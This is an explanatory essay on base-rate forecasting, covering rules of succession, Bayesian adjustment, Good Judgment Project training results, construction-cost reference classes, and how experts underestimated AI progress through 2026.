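The best-known method is Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary case of each outcome (a = b = 1). After 0 dismissals in 50 years, it gives 1/52, or 1.9%. Jeffreys's rule adds half a case of each and gives 0.5/51, or 1.0%. Both assume that the chance is the same every year and that the years are independent. Before any data, Laplace's prior treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, while Jeffreys's favors rates near 0 and 1. Martin and colleagues object that if both priors express ignorance, they ought to agree. Both rules give 50% after 6 events in 12 cases, but after 0 in 50, Laplace's estimate is about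 twice Jeffreys's.

A more serious problem is that both rules imply a 50% chance of a dismissal in the first year. Davidson makes this objection in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), a report on when AI might match people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Laplace's rule, applied to AI research from its beginnings in 1956, gives a 50% chance of success in the first year. Davidson instead based the first-year chance on other ambitious technologies, and favored a value between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100.

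Laplace's rule also assumes that the event can happen, although the constitution, for example, might not allow it. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane assigned a separate probability to the event being impossible. With the corrected formula in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023), a forecaster who starts out 50% sure that presidents never dismiss prime ministers, and otherwise follows Laplace, gets about 0.04%. This is the remaining 1/52 chance that dismissals are possible, multiplied by the 1/52 chance of one this year if they are.

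The assistant can usually improve its forecast by looking at other countries. Suppose presidents with similar powers dismissed 4 prime ministers in 2,000 country-years, a rate of 0.2%. If the assistant uses that rate as a prior with the weight of 500 years, the prior counts as one dismissal in 500 years. Adding the country's own 50 years without a dismissal gives a forecast of 1/550.

| Method | Chance of a dismissal this year |
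|---|---|
| Observed rate | 0% |
| Haldane's, with a 50% prior chance of "never" | 0.04% |
| Other countries' rate, weight of 500 years | 0.18% |
| Jeffreys's rule | 1.0% |
| Laplace's rule | 1.9% |

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, recommend using outside information in this way, but one of their examples shows that the weight must be chosen carefully too. A dye used in medical scans causes a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients, and none of the first 167 patients given a new dye has one. Starting from 0.15% with a weight of only 28 patients, they estimate the new dye's risk at 0.022%, about a seventh of the old dye's. But the old dye would cause no serious reactions in 167 patients 78% of the time, so the new dye's record is very weak evidence that it is safer. The estimate falls so far because a prior with such a low average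 and so little weight puts most of its probability on rates extremely close to zero, and relatively few patients without a reaction are enough to pull the estimate toward them.

Another common shortcut is the Rule of Three, which puts a 95% upper limit of 3/n on the rate of an event that hasn't occurred in n cases. For the president, that limit is 6%. Using the limit as a forecast can be misleading. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening program for metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negative results. To estimate her chance of being ill, Smith and his coauthors needed the test's false positive rate, but no false positive had ever occurred. The upper limit of 3/13,000 implied a chance of illness below 2%, while their own estimate of 1 in 14,000 implied 5.3%. The limit seemed cautious, but it understated the chance that she was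 ill because it assumed a higher rate of false positives.

Laplace's rule has one more defect when the record is a stretch of time. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, imagine a region with no earthquakes in ten years. If the decade is a single trial, the chance of an earthquake in the next decade is 33%. If it is ten yearly trials, the chance is 48%. Their alternative assumes a constant underlying rate and gives the same answer in any unit. After S events in T years, the probability of none in the next t years is:

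(1 + t/T)^−(S + 1)

For the president, this gives a 2.0% chance of a dismissal in one year and 17% in ten. The estimate still counts an imaginary event, so it overstates the risk of events that were always unlikely. If the forecaster started the record at the first known event, she should leave that event out of S, because a record chosen that way was bound to contain it.

### Adjusting for the details of the case

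The 28% forecast doesn't yet use anything that distinguishes this prime minister from others in his position. Suppose his main coalition partner has called a special congress to vote on leaving the government. The assistant judges that parties do this twice as often in governments whose prime minister leaves within the year as in those whose prime minister stays. That 2 is a likelihood ratio, and Bayes' rule says to multiply the odds by it:

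1. A probability of 28% is odds of 0.28/0.72, or 0.39.
2. Multiplying by 2 gives odds of 0.78.
3. Odds of 0.78 are a probability of 0.78/1.78, or about 44%.

The same ratio would raise a 2% forecast only to about 4%. As with the payroll supplier's record, estimating the ratio requires a set of comparable cases. Twelve are too few, so in practice forecasters often rely on judgment to set the ratio.

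The most common mistake at this stage is double counting. The scandal is part of the definition of the 12 cases, so the 28% already reflects it, and an assistant that raises the forecast because of the scandal counts it twice. Moving from 15% to 28% multiplied the odds by about 2.2, and applying that factor again would give 46% without any new information. This mistake is easy to make after shrinkage, because 28% looks low for a government in such trouble. A forecaster who thinks 28% is too low should reconsider the weight of the prior, since counting the scandal again would just undo the shrinkage.

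Double counting can also happen between pieces of evidence. Suppose the prime minister's poll ratings have collapsed too, and this fact also has a ratio of 2. Treating the two facts as independent would raise the forecast from 28% to 61%. But the partner may have called its congress because of the polls, in which case the second fact adds little and the forecast should stay nearer 44%. An assistant can avoid most of these errors by listing the facts it has used and noting whether each one defined the class or adjusted the rate.

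Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, tested explicit updating on 80 forecasting questions. A language model rated how typical each batch of search results would be if the event were going to happen and if it were not, and these ratings supplied the likelihood ratios. To limit double counting, the best version kept only 35% of each ratio's logarithm, which would turn a ratio of 2 into about 1.3 and take the prime minister from 28% to 33%. It had a Brier score of 0.117 (lower is better), compared with 0.136 for the starting probabilities alone and 0.088 for a model that read the same results and stated a new probability directly. Murphy chose the 35% using the same 80 questions, so the method would probably score worse than 0.117 on new ones. The arithmetic is still a good way to check whether an adjustment is reasonable, but models' likelihood ratios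 don't yet seem good enough to replace their overall judgment.

### Averaging classes, and what disagreement means

A simpler method is to average the two original rates, which gives 32.5%. This is close to the 28% from shrinkage only by luck, because the average ignores how many cases are in each class. If the small class had 60 departures in 120 cases, the average would still be 32.5%, but shrinkage would give 45%, because a rate based on 120 cases is more reliable than one based on 12. Shrinkage is the better method when one class contains the other.

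Averaging is more useful when classes overlap but neither contains the other, because it isn't obvious which rate to shrink toward the other. Say 18 of the 60 prime ministers with very low approval ratings left within a year (30%), and this prime minister's ratings are equally low. Averaging this with the 28% rate for scandals gives 29%. But both rates are about twice the general 15%, and a prime minister with both problems may be in more danger than one with either, which an average can't reflect because it never exceeds the higher rate. If the problems were independent sources of risk, multiplying the general odds by the increase associated with each would give 49%. If his ratings are low only because of the scandal, 29% is about right.

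The forecaster can also weight classes by how well they have predicted so far. Davidson did this with competing forecasting rules, giving each an initial weight and then raising the weights of those under which the actual record was more likely. Suppose two earlier prime ministers of this country, neither of them among the 12, survived a year in the same position. The chance of both surviving was 72% (0.85²) at the 15% rate and 25% at the 50% rate. If the two classes started with equal weight, their weights would now be 74% and 26%, and the weighted average would be 24%. Two cases shouldn't change a forecast much, but with a longer record this is a good way to set the weights.

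If several reasonable classes give similar rates, the choice between them hardly matters. If the rates differ as much as 15% and 50%, the forecast depends heavily on the choice, and the assistant should investigate why they differ. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because if the true rate for the 12 were 15%, six or more of them would leave only about once in 200 tries. It becomes more plausible if the assistant tried dozens of definitions before settling on this one. More probably, minority governments or scandals make departures more common, and prime ministers in general are too broad a class to shrink towards. If 12 of the 48 minority governments in the record lost their prime minister (25%), shrinking towards that rate with the same weight gives 34% instead of 28%.

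Those two forecasts are close enough that the user would probably plan the same way for either. The 29% and 49% forecasts for a prime minister with low ratings are further apart, and more arithmetic won't reconcile them. The assistant should instead check whether his ratings were already low before the scandal broke.

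## Do people forecast better when they start from base rates?

In a four-year forecasting experiment, volunteers who took a short course that covered base rates scored 6% to 12% better than volunteers who didn't. It is much less clear how much of that gain came from the base rates.

### The Good Judgment Project

From 2011 to 2015, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for US intelligence agencies, held a forecasting tournament for five university-based teams. One early question was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before January 1, 2012. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers. In *Forecasting tournaments* (2014), Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues credit four methods: training the forecasters, having them work in teams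 and prediction markets, grouping the best ones together, and combining everyone's forecasts with algorithms.

The project chose at random which volunteers to train, so the groups should otherwise have been alike. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) describes the course, which took less than an hour. In the first year, volunteers learned to find comparison classes (another name for reference classes) and their base rates, average several estimates, use statistical models and past trends, and watch for common biases. By the third year, the course had become a ten-point checklist with comparison classes at the top. It also covered when to update a forecast and the politics behind a question, such as who holds power and what they want.

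Trained volunteers did better every year:

| Year | Brier score, untrained | Brier score, trained | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–12 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% |
| 2012–13 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 2013–14 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 2014–15 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

These scores are on Brier's original 0-to-2 scale. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who is always 70% sure of her answers to yes-or-no questions would score 0.42, like the untrained group in the first year. If she could be 74% sure and still be perfectly calibrated, she would score 0.38. That is a good improvement for an hour's work, though not a dramatic one. The figures cover only people who answered more than 30 questions, so the two groups may have differed a little in which people kept answering.

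Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, found that training improved both calibration and discrimination in the first two years. Among people working alone in the first year, training improved scores by 0.04 in both the first week of a question and the middle two weeks. A base rate should help most in the first week, when there is little news to go on, so the equal gains suggest that trained volunteers may have been doing something else better as well. Base rates could still be the cause, because a good starting point can improve later forecasts too.

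### How much of the gain came from base rates?

The experiment compared whole courses and did not test lessons on base rates alone. A second course from the first year, called scenario training, came closest to testing this. It taught people to question their assumptions, look for the main causes at work, and imagine the best and worst cases. Chang and colleagues found that it improved scores by 11%, about as much as the course with base rates. Mellers and colleagues, whose larger sample included people working in teams, found that it helped, but less than the other course. So volunteers could get much of the benefit without any lesson on comparison classes. However, scenario training did warn them against predicting change too often, which may have had a similar effect to showing them a low base rate.

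In the fourth year, the researchers asked trained volunteers to tick which of the ten principles they had used in explaining each forecast. Comparison classes had the best average standardized score of the ten, at 0.17 across 580 explanations (lower is better). The average was 0.42 for all explanations with a box ticked and 0.49 for those of untrained volunteers. When Chang and colleagues analyzed all ten principles together, only comparison classes were significantly linked to better accuracy.

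This evidence is weaker than it looks. "Post-mortem analysis", which means reviewing past forecasts to learn from them, was associated with the worst score, 1.04, but it is unlikely to make anyone a worse forecaster. Chang and colleagues point out that people usually carry out post-mortems after they have got something wrong. The result for comparison classes could be misleading in the opposite direction if better forecasters are more likely to use them. The scores allow for how hard each question was, but not for who answered it.

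Comparison classes were also rare, cited in fewer than one in eleven of the trained volunteers' explanations. Excluding those explanations reduces the gap between the trained and untrained groups by only about a quarter. Even when trained volunteers ticked no box, they averaged 0.37, well ahead of the untrained group. They may have been using base rates without saying so, but the ticked boxes can't show that.

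### What forecasters wrote

A more direct approach is to look for comparison classes in the rationales. In *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues took 100 questions from a 2019 tournament and picked two rationales for each, one that used a comparison class and one that didn't. They then trained a program to tell the two kinds apart by their words. Words about time and data, such as "past", "average" and "ranged", were among the most useful. The program then scored other rationales from 0 to 1 for how likely they were to contain a comparison class.

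One of the researchers graded more than 300 further rationales by hand, and the program's scores correlated at 0.52 with those grades (1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none), which makes the program a usable but rough measure. It relies on single words, so its scores also don't show whether a forecaster chose a sensible class or whether the class influenced the forecast.

Karvetski and colleagues applied the program to two groups. The first was 485 workers from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Workers whose rationales scored higher for comparison classes were more accurate, with a correlation of 0.18. The second group came from the Good Judgment Project and ranged from untrained volunteers to superforecasters, whom the project picked each year from the top 2%. The correlation in this group was 0.32, the highest of any feature they measured. Comparison classes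 therefore account for about 3% of the variation in accuracy in the first group and 10% in the second (the square of each correlation).

Longer rationales tended to score higher for comparison classes, and people who wrote more were also somewhat more accurate. But in both groups, length alone predicted accuracy significantly less well than the program's scores did, so the scores reflected more than effort. In the fourth year, the program's scores had a correlation of 0.33 with accuracy, compared with 0.15 for the boxes volunteers ticked to describe their own reasoning.

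The 0.32 still doesn't isolate the effect of using a comparison class. Superforecasters were in the sample because they had been accurate, and they had also taken the training, worked in teams and written the longest rationales. Any of these could make a person both more accurate and more likely to mention a comparison class.

Random assignment helps to separate the possibilities. After adjusting for length, training raised the comparison-class score by about 0.02, and so did working in a team. Karvetski and colleagues call the effect of training strong, but 0.02 is small on a scale from 0 to 1. Teamwork improved accuracy twice as much as training did (0.18 standard deviations compared with 0.09). If comparison classes were the main reason accuracy improved, we would expect teamwork to have raised the comparison-class score more than training did.

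A side experiment in the fourth year raises a greater worry about teaching this habit, because it suggests that people can learn to write like good forecasters faster than they learn to forecast well. The researchers told some trained volunteers that they would be judged on how well their rationales followed the course's guidelines, not on accuracy. Among volunteers working alone, this group wrote 62 words on average, compared with 46 for other trained volunteers, but was no more accurate. Across the whole data set, Karvetski and colleagues estimate that judging people this way raised the comparison-class score by as much as training did, but raised accuracy by less than half as much.

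### Railways, tunnels and trams

Planners' estimates for large construction projects are wrong in a predictable direction. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to project management*, reports that after adjusting for inflation, rail projects cost an average of 45% more than planned, bridges and tunnels 34% more, and roads 20% more. Rail lines also attracted about half the passengers that planners expected. The cost estimates had not improved in 70 years.

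Flyvbjerg, a planning researcher, attributes low cost estimates both to honest optimism and to planners deliberately understating costs so that their project gets the money instead of someone else's. Reference class forecasting can correct for both because it relies on what earlier projects actually cost. A planner collects similar past projects, calculates how far their costs exceeded the estimates, and adds a corresponding percentage, called an uplift, to the new estimate.

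The size of the uplift depends on how much risk the planner will accept. Wikipedia's article *Reference class forecasting* gives figures for a tram project in Edinburgh. Consultants added 40% to the estimate, reaching £357 million, to give the project an even chance of staying within budget. For an 80% chance, they added 57% and reached £400 million. The payroll user's assistant could likewise add time to her supplier's promise of four months, if it had data on how late suppliers usually are on such promises.

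The record of overruns shows that the usual estimates are bad, but reference class forecasts could be inaccurate too. In *The accuracy of hybrid estimating approaches?*, Liu, Wehbe and Sisovic (2010) wrote that organizations were increasingly adopting the method although there was still little evidence on its accuracy. In *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management*, Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016) compared it on real projects with computer simulations of what might go wrong and with earned value management, which extrapolates from a project's progress and spending so far. Reference class forecasting was the most accurate for both cost and time.

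The accuracy of reference class forecasting depends on how the planner chooses the class. In *Reference Class Forecasting to improve time and cost forecasts*, Servranckx, Vanhoucke and Aouam asked 76 project managers which features make projects similar, and tested the best six on 52 completed projects. In their preliminary results, matching projects on one feature improved duration forecasts by 2.2 percentage points on average. Matching on five improved them by 6.9 points, and adding a sixth reduced the gain to 6.6. The pattern for costs was similar, with smaller gains.

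So a more similar reference class seems to be better even when it is smaller, up to a point. That point is uncertain because there were only 52 projects. Six features with just two levels each would create 64 possible classes, more than the number of projects. The published version, *Practical application of reference class forecasting for cost and time estimations* (2021), warns that matching on more features makes the results less reliable for this reason.

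They also tried a larger uplift that accounted for how much past overruns had varied. This made the forecasts less accurate than the managers' original ones, probably because it overcorrected. The Edinburgh figures show why that can happen. The consultants chose £400 million so that the project would probably cost less, so it is a poor best guess even though it may be a prudent budget. An assistant should therefore find out whether the payroll user wants to know when her project will probably finish or how long she should keep paying for the old software.

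### Starting outside and adjusting in small steps

Superforecasters adjust base rates rather than simply reporting them. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, summarizes Tetlock's advice to start with the outside view and then adjust for the details of the case. Most adjustments should be small, with an occasional large one when the news justifies it. The advice draws partly on interviews with superforecasters, and Kokotajlo finds it hard to tell how much of it comes from data.

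Kokotajlo also cites an earlier tournament of Tetlock's, from 1987 to 2003, in which simple algorithms beat all the experts. He takes this as strong evidence for the outside view. It is evidence against relying on expert judgment, but some of the algorithms just extended a country's own recent trend instead of looking at what happened in similar countries.

Mellers and colleagues describe a case in which the recommended approach went wrong. In September 2011, the tournament asked whether there would be a lethal confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20%, the base rate for a four-month period, and lowered their forecasts as weeks passed without one. On December 11, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on the question, worse than the 1.31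 of untrained people working alone. Constant forecasts of about 15% and 19% would have earned the same scores, so the difference in judgment was small. The method shouldn't be abandoned because one event with a 20% chance happened.

The forecasters were right to lower their estimate as time passed. If the prime minister has a 28% chance of leaving within twelve months and his risk is constant, then once he has lasted six months, he has only a 15% chance of leaving in the remaining six. Even if there has been no news, a forecaster who enters 28% again at that point has not accounted for the shorter time left.

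Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (*Small steps to accuracy*, 2020) studied how 515 Good Judgment Project volunteers revised their forecasts on 481 questions. The average revision was 20 percentage points. The researchers analyzed superforecasters separately. Their revisions averaged 11 points, and they made about five forecasts per question, compared with two for the others. Among the 515, people who made small, frequent revisions had a Brier score of 0.29 on the 0-to-2 scale, where lower is better, while those who made large, infrequent ones scored 0.43. People who often re-entered the same forecast tended to be less accurate.

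When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated the final forecasts as if everyone had made smaller revisions, accuracy fell by up to 4%. Making the revisions 20% to 30% larger improved it by 0.3%. Small revisions went with accuracy mainly because the people who made them had better first forecasts, and so had less to correct. Suppose the evidence eventually justifies a 40% chance that the prime minister will leave. Someone who started from the 28% base rate has to move 12 points, while someone who started at 5% because the prime minister seemed confident on television has to move 35. Frequent revisions were unrelated to the accuracy of first forecasts, but they were the best predictor of accurate final ones.

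Training made volunteers' revisions about 12% smaller, although the course never told them to make small ones. Atanasov and colleagues suggest that starting from base rates may have led volunteers to give less weight to each new story. They estimate that smaller revisions account for 29% of the benefit of training, with a 95% interval from 9% to 55%. Given their simulation, this share probably reflects better starting points more than cautious revision. This is the best sign in these experiments that base rates contributed to the gain, but it is indirect, because training could have improved first forecasts in other ways.

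### Does this carry over to a model?

Flyvbjerg describes an experiment with students that may be the human result most relevant to an assistant. New college students expected, on average, to do better than 84% of their peers. When researchers asked another group about their own and their peers' entrance scores before asking for the same prediction, the average fell by 20%. Both groups already had this information, but like Fox with his curriculum teams, the students needed a question to make them use it. A language model that has read about thousands of late projects could plausibly benefit from the same kind of prompting.

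Other parts of the evidence carry over less well to models. Planners underestimate costs partly because they want their projects to go ahead. A model has no such stake, although it can pick up a user's optimism from her description of the project. And according to Entropic Thoughts' *Forecasting Accuracy*, a summary of a 2021 analysis of forecasting skill, most known ways of improving human forecasts work by reducing noise, or random variation in judgments. Training people reduces this noise slightly. A developer can reduce a model's noise more directly by asking the same question several times and averaging the answers, so lessons on base rates might help a model less than they helped people.

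The volunteers could easily look up how often something had happened, but a model working from memory may produce a believable count that is wrong. Starting from a bad base rate could then be worse than not using one.

This evidence is enough to justify an experiment in teaching a model to start from base rates, but not to predict how much it would help. The 6% to 12% gain came from a whole course taken by educated volunteers. The results for volunteers judged on their rationales are a reason not to reward a model just for mentioning base rates. One missing experiment would be much easier to run with models. A developer could train two copies of the same model on the same course, leave the lesson on comparison classes out of one, and score both on the same questions.

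## When do base rates mislead?

Companies often replace payroll software, so the payroll user's assistant can find projects like hers. But she might instead ask whether AI will have replaced her company's accountants in 20 years. The assistant could compare them with bank tellers, most of whom kept their jobs for decades after cash machines arrived, or with telephone operators, most of whom lost their jobs to automatic exchanges. Its answer would depend almost entirely on which of these two classes it chose.

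Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher best known for warning that AI could destroy humanity, thinks this is the usual situation with distant or novel questions. He objects that in the experiments favoring the outside view, the new case comes from the same population as the old ones. For example, people use the dates they finished their Christmas shopping in earlier years to predict when they will finish this year. For events 20 years away, a forecaster may have a hundred classes to choose from, and Yudkowsky argues that picking one amounts to assuming the conclusion. He thinks that if the new case differs from the members of a class more than they differ from each other, the forecaster is only drawing an analogy.

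Yudkowsky somewhat understates the evidence, because the Good Judgment Project's questions about prime ministers and naval clashes were less repetitive than Christmas shopping. But most of those questions were about events months away, so good results on them don't show that the method works over 20 years.

Defenders of the outside view reply that the line between a class and an analogy isn't sharp. Even predicting this year's shopping from the last ten years assumes that nothing important has changed. They also point out that people who reject a rough class have to judge from the details, and many people forecast worse that way. A forecaster who remembers earlier landslide elections would expect the losing party to recover from a new one, even though the winning party often looks unbeatable at the time. Economic growth has continued despite repeated fears that shortages of coal, food or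 oil would end it.

Yudkowsky responds with the examples of nuclear weapons, powered flight and the internet, which had no close precedents. Nobody compiled either list by a fixed rule, so we can't use them to tell which mistake is more common. The defenders have a good argument for consulting a rough reference class when the alternative is a vivid story, but that argument doesn't justify much confidence in the resulting rate.

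Part of the disagreement is over what "outside view" means. Summarizing Tetlock's advice had made Kokotajlo enthusiastic about the outside view, but two years later he decided that the term was doing more harm than good. People around him used it for counting similar cases, but also for extending trends, averaging several methods, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias by intuition, and dismissing ideas that sounded like science fiction. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class. The term gave the other practices credibility that came from experiments with reference classes.

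Kokotajlo proposed dropping the term "outside view" and naming the specific practice instead. This is good advice for an assistant, because a user can check "5 of 25 similar companies gave up" but not "the outside view suggests this is unlikely." Yudkowsky worried that people would start calling everything "reference class forecasting." They might, but a user could then at least ask which cases are in the class.

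### How a record can mislead

Base rates can mislead when the process that produced the record has changed. In the earlier example, 30 of 200 prime ministers left within a year (15%). Suppose politics has since become less stable, and 5 of the next 10 leave within a year. Adding them to the record raises the rate only to 17%, because the old cases outnumber the new ones. A long record normally helps, but after a change it makes the forecast slower to respond. At the old rate, five or more departures out of ten would happen only about 1% of the time, so an assistant that counted recent cases separately would have good reason to suspect a change.

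A record can also omit cases that left no trace. Suppose 100 companies replace their payroll software and 30 give up. Half of the successful projects get a write-up in a trade magazine or on a supplier's website, but only a tenth of the failures do. An assistant that searches the web will find 35 successes and 3 failures, and calculate a failure rate of 8% when the true rate is 30%. Finding more cases in the same places wouldn't help. The record of 117 heroin couriers in Shonubi's case had the opposite gap, because it left out everyone who got through customs. Human extinction is an extreme example, because anyone who looks will find that it has never happened, however great the risk was.

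Base rates also mislead when a trend is treated as a fixed rate. In the last quarter of 2024, driverless cars provided an estimated 0.27% of ride-hailing trips in the US. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland assumed that this share would roughly double every year, which gives 2.2% in 2027 and 17.3% in 2030. A forecaster who used the 2024 share as a base rate would have predicted 0.27% for both years.

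Finally, a forecast can change the outcome. If the assistant tells the payroll user that one project in five fails, she may hire an experienced manager and save her project. The warning was useful, but it will look too pessimistic when someone scores it. A forecast can also help cause what it predicts. If an assistant told millions of depositors that their bank had a 10% chance of failing, it could start a run on the bank. Past failures that happened without such a warning would then be a poor guide to what happened next.

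### Forecasts of AI progress

Forecasters have made many precise predictions about AI, and most have been too low. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts took part in a tournament on risks to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the 38 questions whose outcomes were known by mid-2025 and found that both groups had underestimated AI progress and overestimated progress in climate technology. The institute reports that the superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts 8.6%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

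The institute now runs a regular survey of more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters, which *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes. Some of the forecasts below come from it:

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Best score on FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Benjamin Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
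| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | 14% (median expert) | 33% soon after the survey closed |
| Longest software task AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3.5 hours (median superforecaster) | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| AI solves a Millennium Prize problem in 2026 | 5% (top human and AI forecasters) | Apparent solution in September 2026, not yet formally validated |

The revenue and FrontierMath figures come from *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems. Todd's FrontierMath forecast of 32% was higher than most. Annualized revenue is recent revenue scaled up to a full year.

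The LiveCodeBench miss is less dramatic than it looks. This difficult programming test had only 15 problems in the relevant set, according to a comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. At the time of the survey, the best models had solved one problem each. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then solved five, or 33%, but earlier models had solved three different problems between them. Still, the median expert had not expected the best score to reach 33% until the end of 2030.

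The length of a software task is the time a human expert would need to complete it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the record for AI models was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. Before the survey closed, METR, which runs the test, had measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new Anthropic model. The superforecasters expected the record for the whole year to be only slightly higher than that.

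The Millennium Prize problems are seven mathematical questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered prizes since 2000. People had solved one of them in 25 years, which suggests a rate of 4% a year. Mayland thought this was too high, because mathematicians had known of the problems for about 100 years on average. One solution in 700 problem-years implies less than a 1% chance that any of the remaining six will be solved in a given year. Both rates come almost entirely from years when mathematicians had no useful help from AI. In September 2026, AI seems to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the motion of fluids, though Todd notes that formal validation could take several years.

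Mayland put the chance by 2027 at 2%, and he may well be right, because the question required the Clay Institute to recognize the solution, which it does only after at least two years. He put the chance by 2030 at 40%, about twice the panel's median. A mathematician who asks an assistant whether to keep working on one of these problems wants to know when someone will solve it, so a low probability based on the prize rules would be correct but of little use to her.

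Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He chose which forecasts to review, so his article isn't a systematic count. But most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on economic output and employment by now, and Todd thinks they were right.

Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, calls AI an anomaly in which forecasting techniques that work elsewhere seem to fail, but reports that some experts don't think there is a problem. One argument for their view is that questions about AI aren't independent, because better models raise test scores, revenue and the chance of a proof together. Ten independent medians would all prove too low only about once in 1,000 tries, but when the outcomes are linked, ten misses in one year may be little more evidence of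 a faulty technique than one miss.

Misses in different years are harder to explain that way. The 2022 forecasts were too low, and so were forecasts of AI revenue for 2025 and 2026. The errors about climate technology went the other way, so these forecasters weren't underestimating technology in general. There was probably a problem with how they forecast AI, although a few unusually fast years could produce much of the same pattern.

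### Would the recent trend have done better?

For revenue, the choice of class makes a large difference. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI’s most important number*, give OpenAI and Anthropic a combined $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion a year later and $30 billion at the start of 2026. They note that technology companies with more than $1 billion in revenue very rarely more than double it in a year. Here is what three methods would have given for the end of 2026:

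| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Revenue doubles, which is already rare for large technology companies | $60 billion |
| Growth returns to its 2024 rate (3.1 times) | $93 billion |
| Growth continues at its 2025 rate (4.7 times) | $141 billion |

By August, revenue was $105 billion, so the first two forecasts were already too low with four months left. The superforecasters' forecast of $90 billion was close to the second one. They evidently hadn't treated the two companies as ordinary large firms, but they hadn't expected the latest growth rate to last either.

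The trend would also have helped forecast progress on software tasks. A commenter under *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimated that the length of task AI could complete 80% of the time was doubling every 125 days. At that rate, it would grow from 1.5 hours on April 20 to about 6 hours by the end of the year. Todd forecast 6 hours, and in October his forecast appeared to be on course.

Choosing the right trend is easy afterwards, so the harder test is whether anyone could have justified the choice in advance. At the start of 2025, repeating the previous year's growth would have given $20 billion for the end of that year, and doubling would have given $13 billion. In March 2025, the median of nine forecasts on Metaculus' *Total OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI annualized revenues 2025* (2024) was $17.5 billion. The true figure was about $30 billion even without xAI. So by January 2026, anyone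 could see that the trend had been the most accurate of these methods for 2025 but had still been too low.

Some forecasters looked at the trend and doubted it. In the discussion under *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, one wrote that straight lines on a graph implied $100 billion for Anthropic and $60 billion for OpenAI by the end of 2026, but found it hard to believe that Anthropic would overtake OpenAI by so much with less computing power. By the end of July, Anthropic had reportedly reached $65 billion, while OpenAI had a little over $40 billion in August.

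The doubts had some basis, because OpenAI's revenue growth had already slowed from more than tenfold in 2023, after the launch of ChatGPT, to threefold in 2024. If frontier AI revenue kept tripling every year, You and Bye calculate, it would match the present world economy in about six years, so the trend probably has to slow at some point. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the end of 2026 may be too high.

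Todd says many of his forecasts were low because he compromised. In early 2025, he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue or return to its earlier pace, so he often chose a number halfway between the two. That was a reasonable response to conflicting reference classes, but he could have given more weight to the faster trend as it continued.

He also says he measured progress in the wrong units. On the kind of curve these tests followed, a rise from 2% to 4% was as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who expected steady progress but measured it in percentage points would have predicted a rise from 10% to only 12%.

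### When rejecting the base rate is the mistake

Kokotajlo's own forecasts include an example of the opposite error. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) reviews predictions about 2026 that Kokotajlo published in 2021. Most of the technical ones held up, including that chatbots would write notes to themselves while reasoning and then develop into agents, but most of the political and cultural ones did not. For example, he expected the internet to split into separate ideological blocs, and it didn't.

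*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and others published in 2025, shows a similar pattern. Its technical forecasts are roughly on track, but it described China bringing its AI laboratories and computing power under central control by mid-2026. Nardo points out that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, three leading Chinese developers, still compete independently.

Governments seldom merge the competing companies of a successful industry within a year or two, so the scenario could be right only if AI was important enough to make China an exception. A rapid rise in test scores doesn't show that governments have started to act faster, though such exceptional technical progress makes it tempting to treat everything connected with AI as exceptional. This one wrong detail is weak evidence about the writers' judgment in general, because the scenario described only the course of events they thought most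 likely. But it does show why a forecaster needs a separate reason for rejecting each base rate.

### Signs that were there beforehand

Repeated errors in the same direction were the clearest warning about forecasts of AI progress. In September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on three AI tests. That was two months before the start of the survey in which the median expert predicted 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro. An assistant that keeps its old forecasts could check them for this pattern before answering a similar question, giving more weight to errors from different years than to several errors from the same year.

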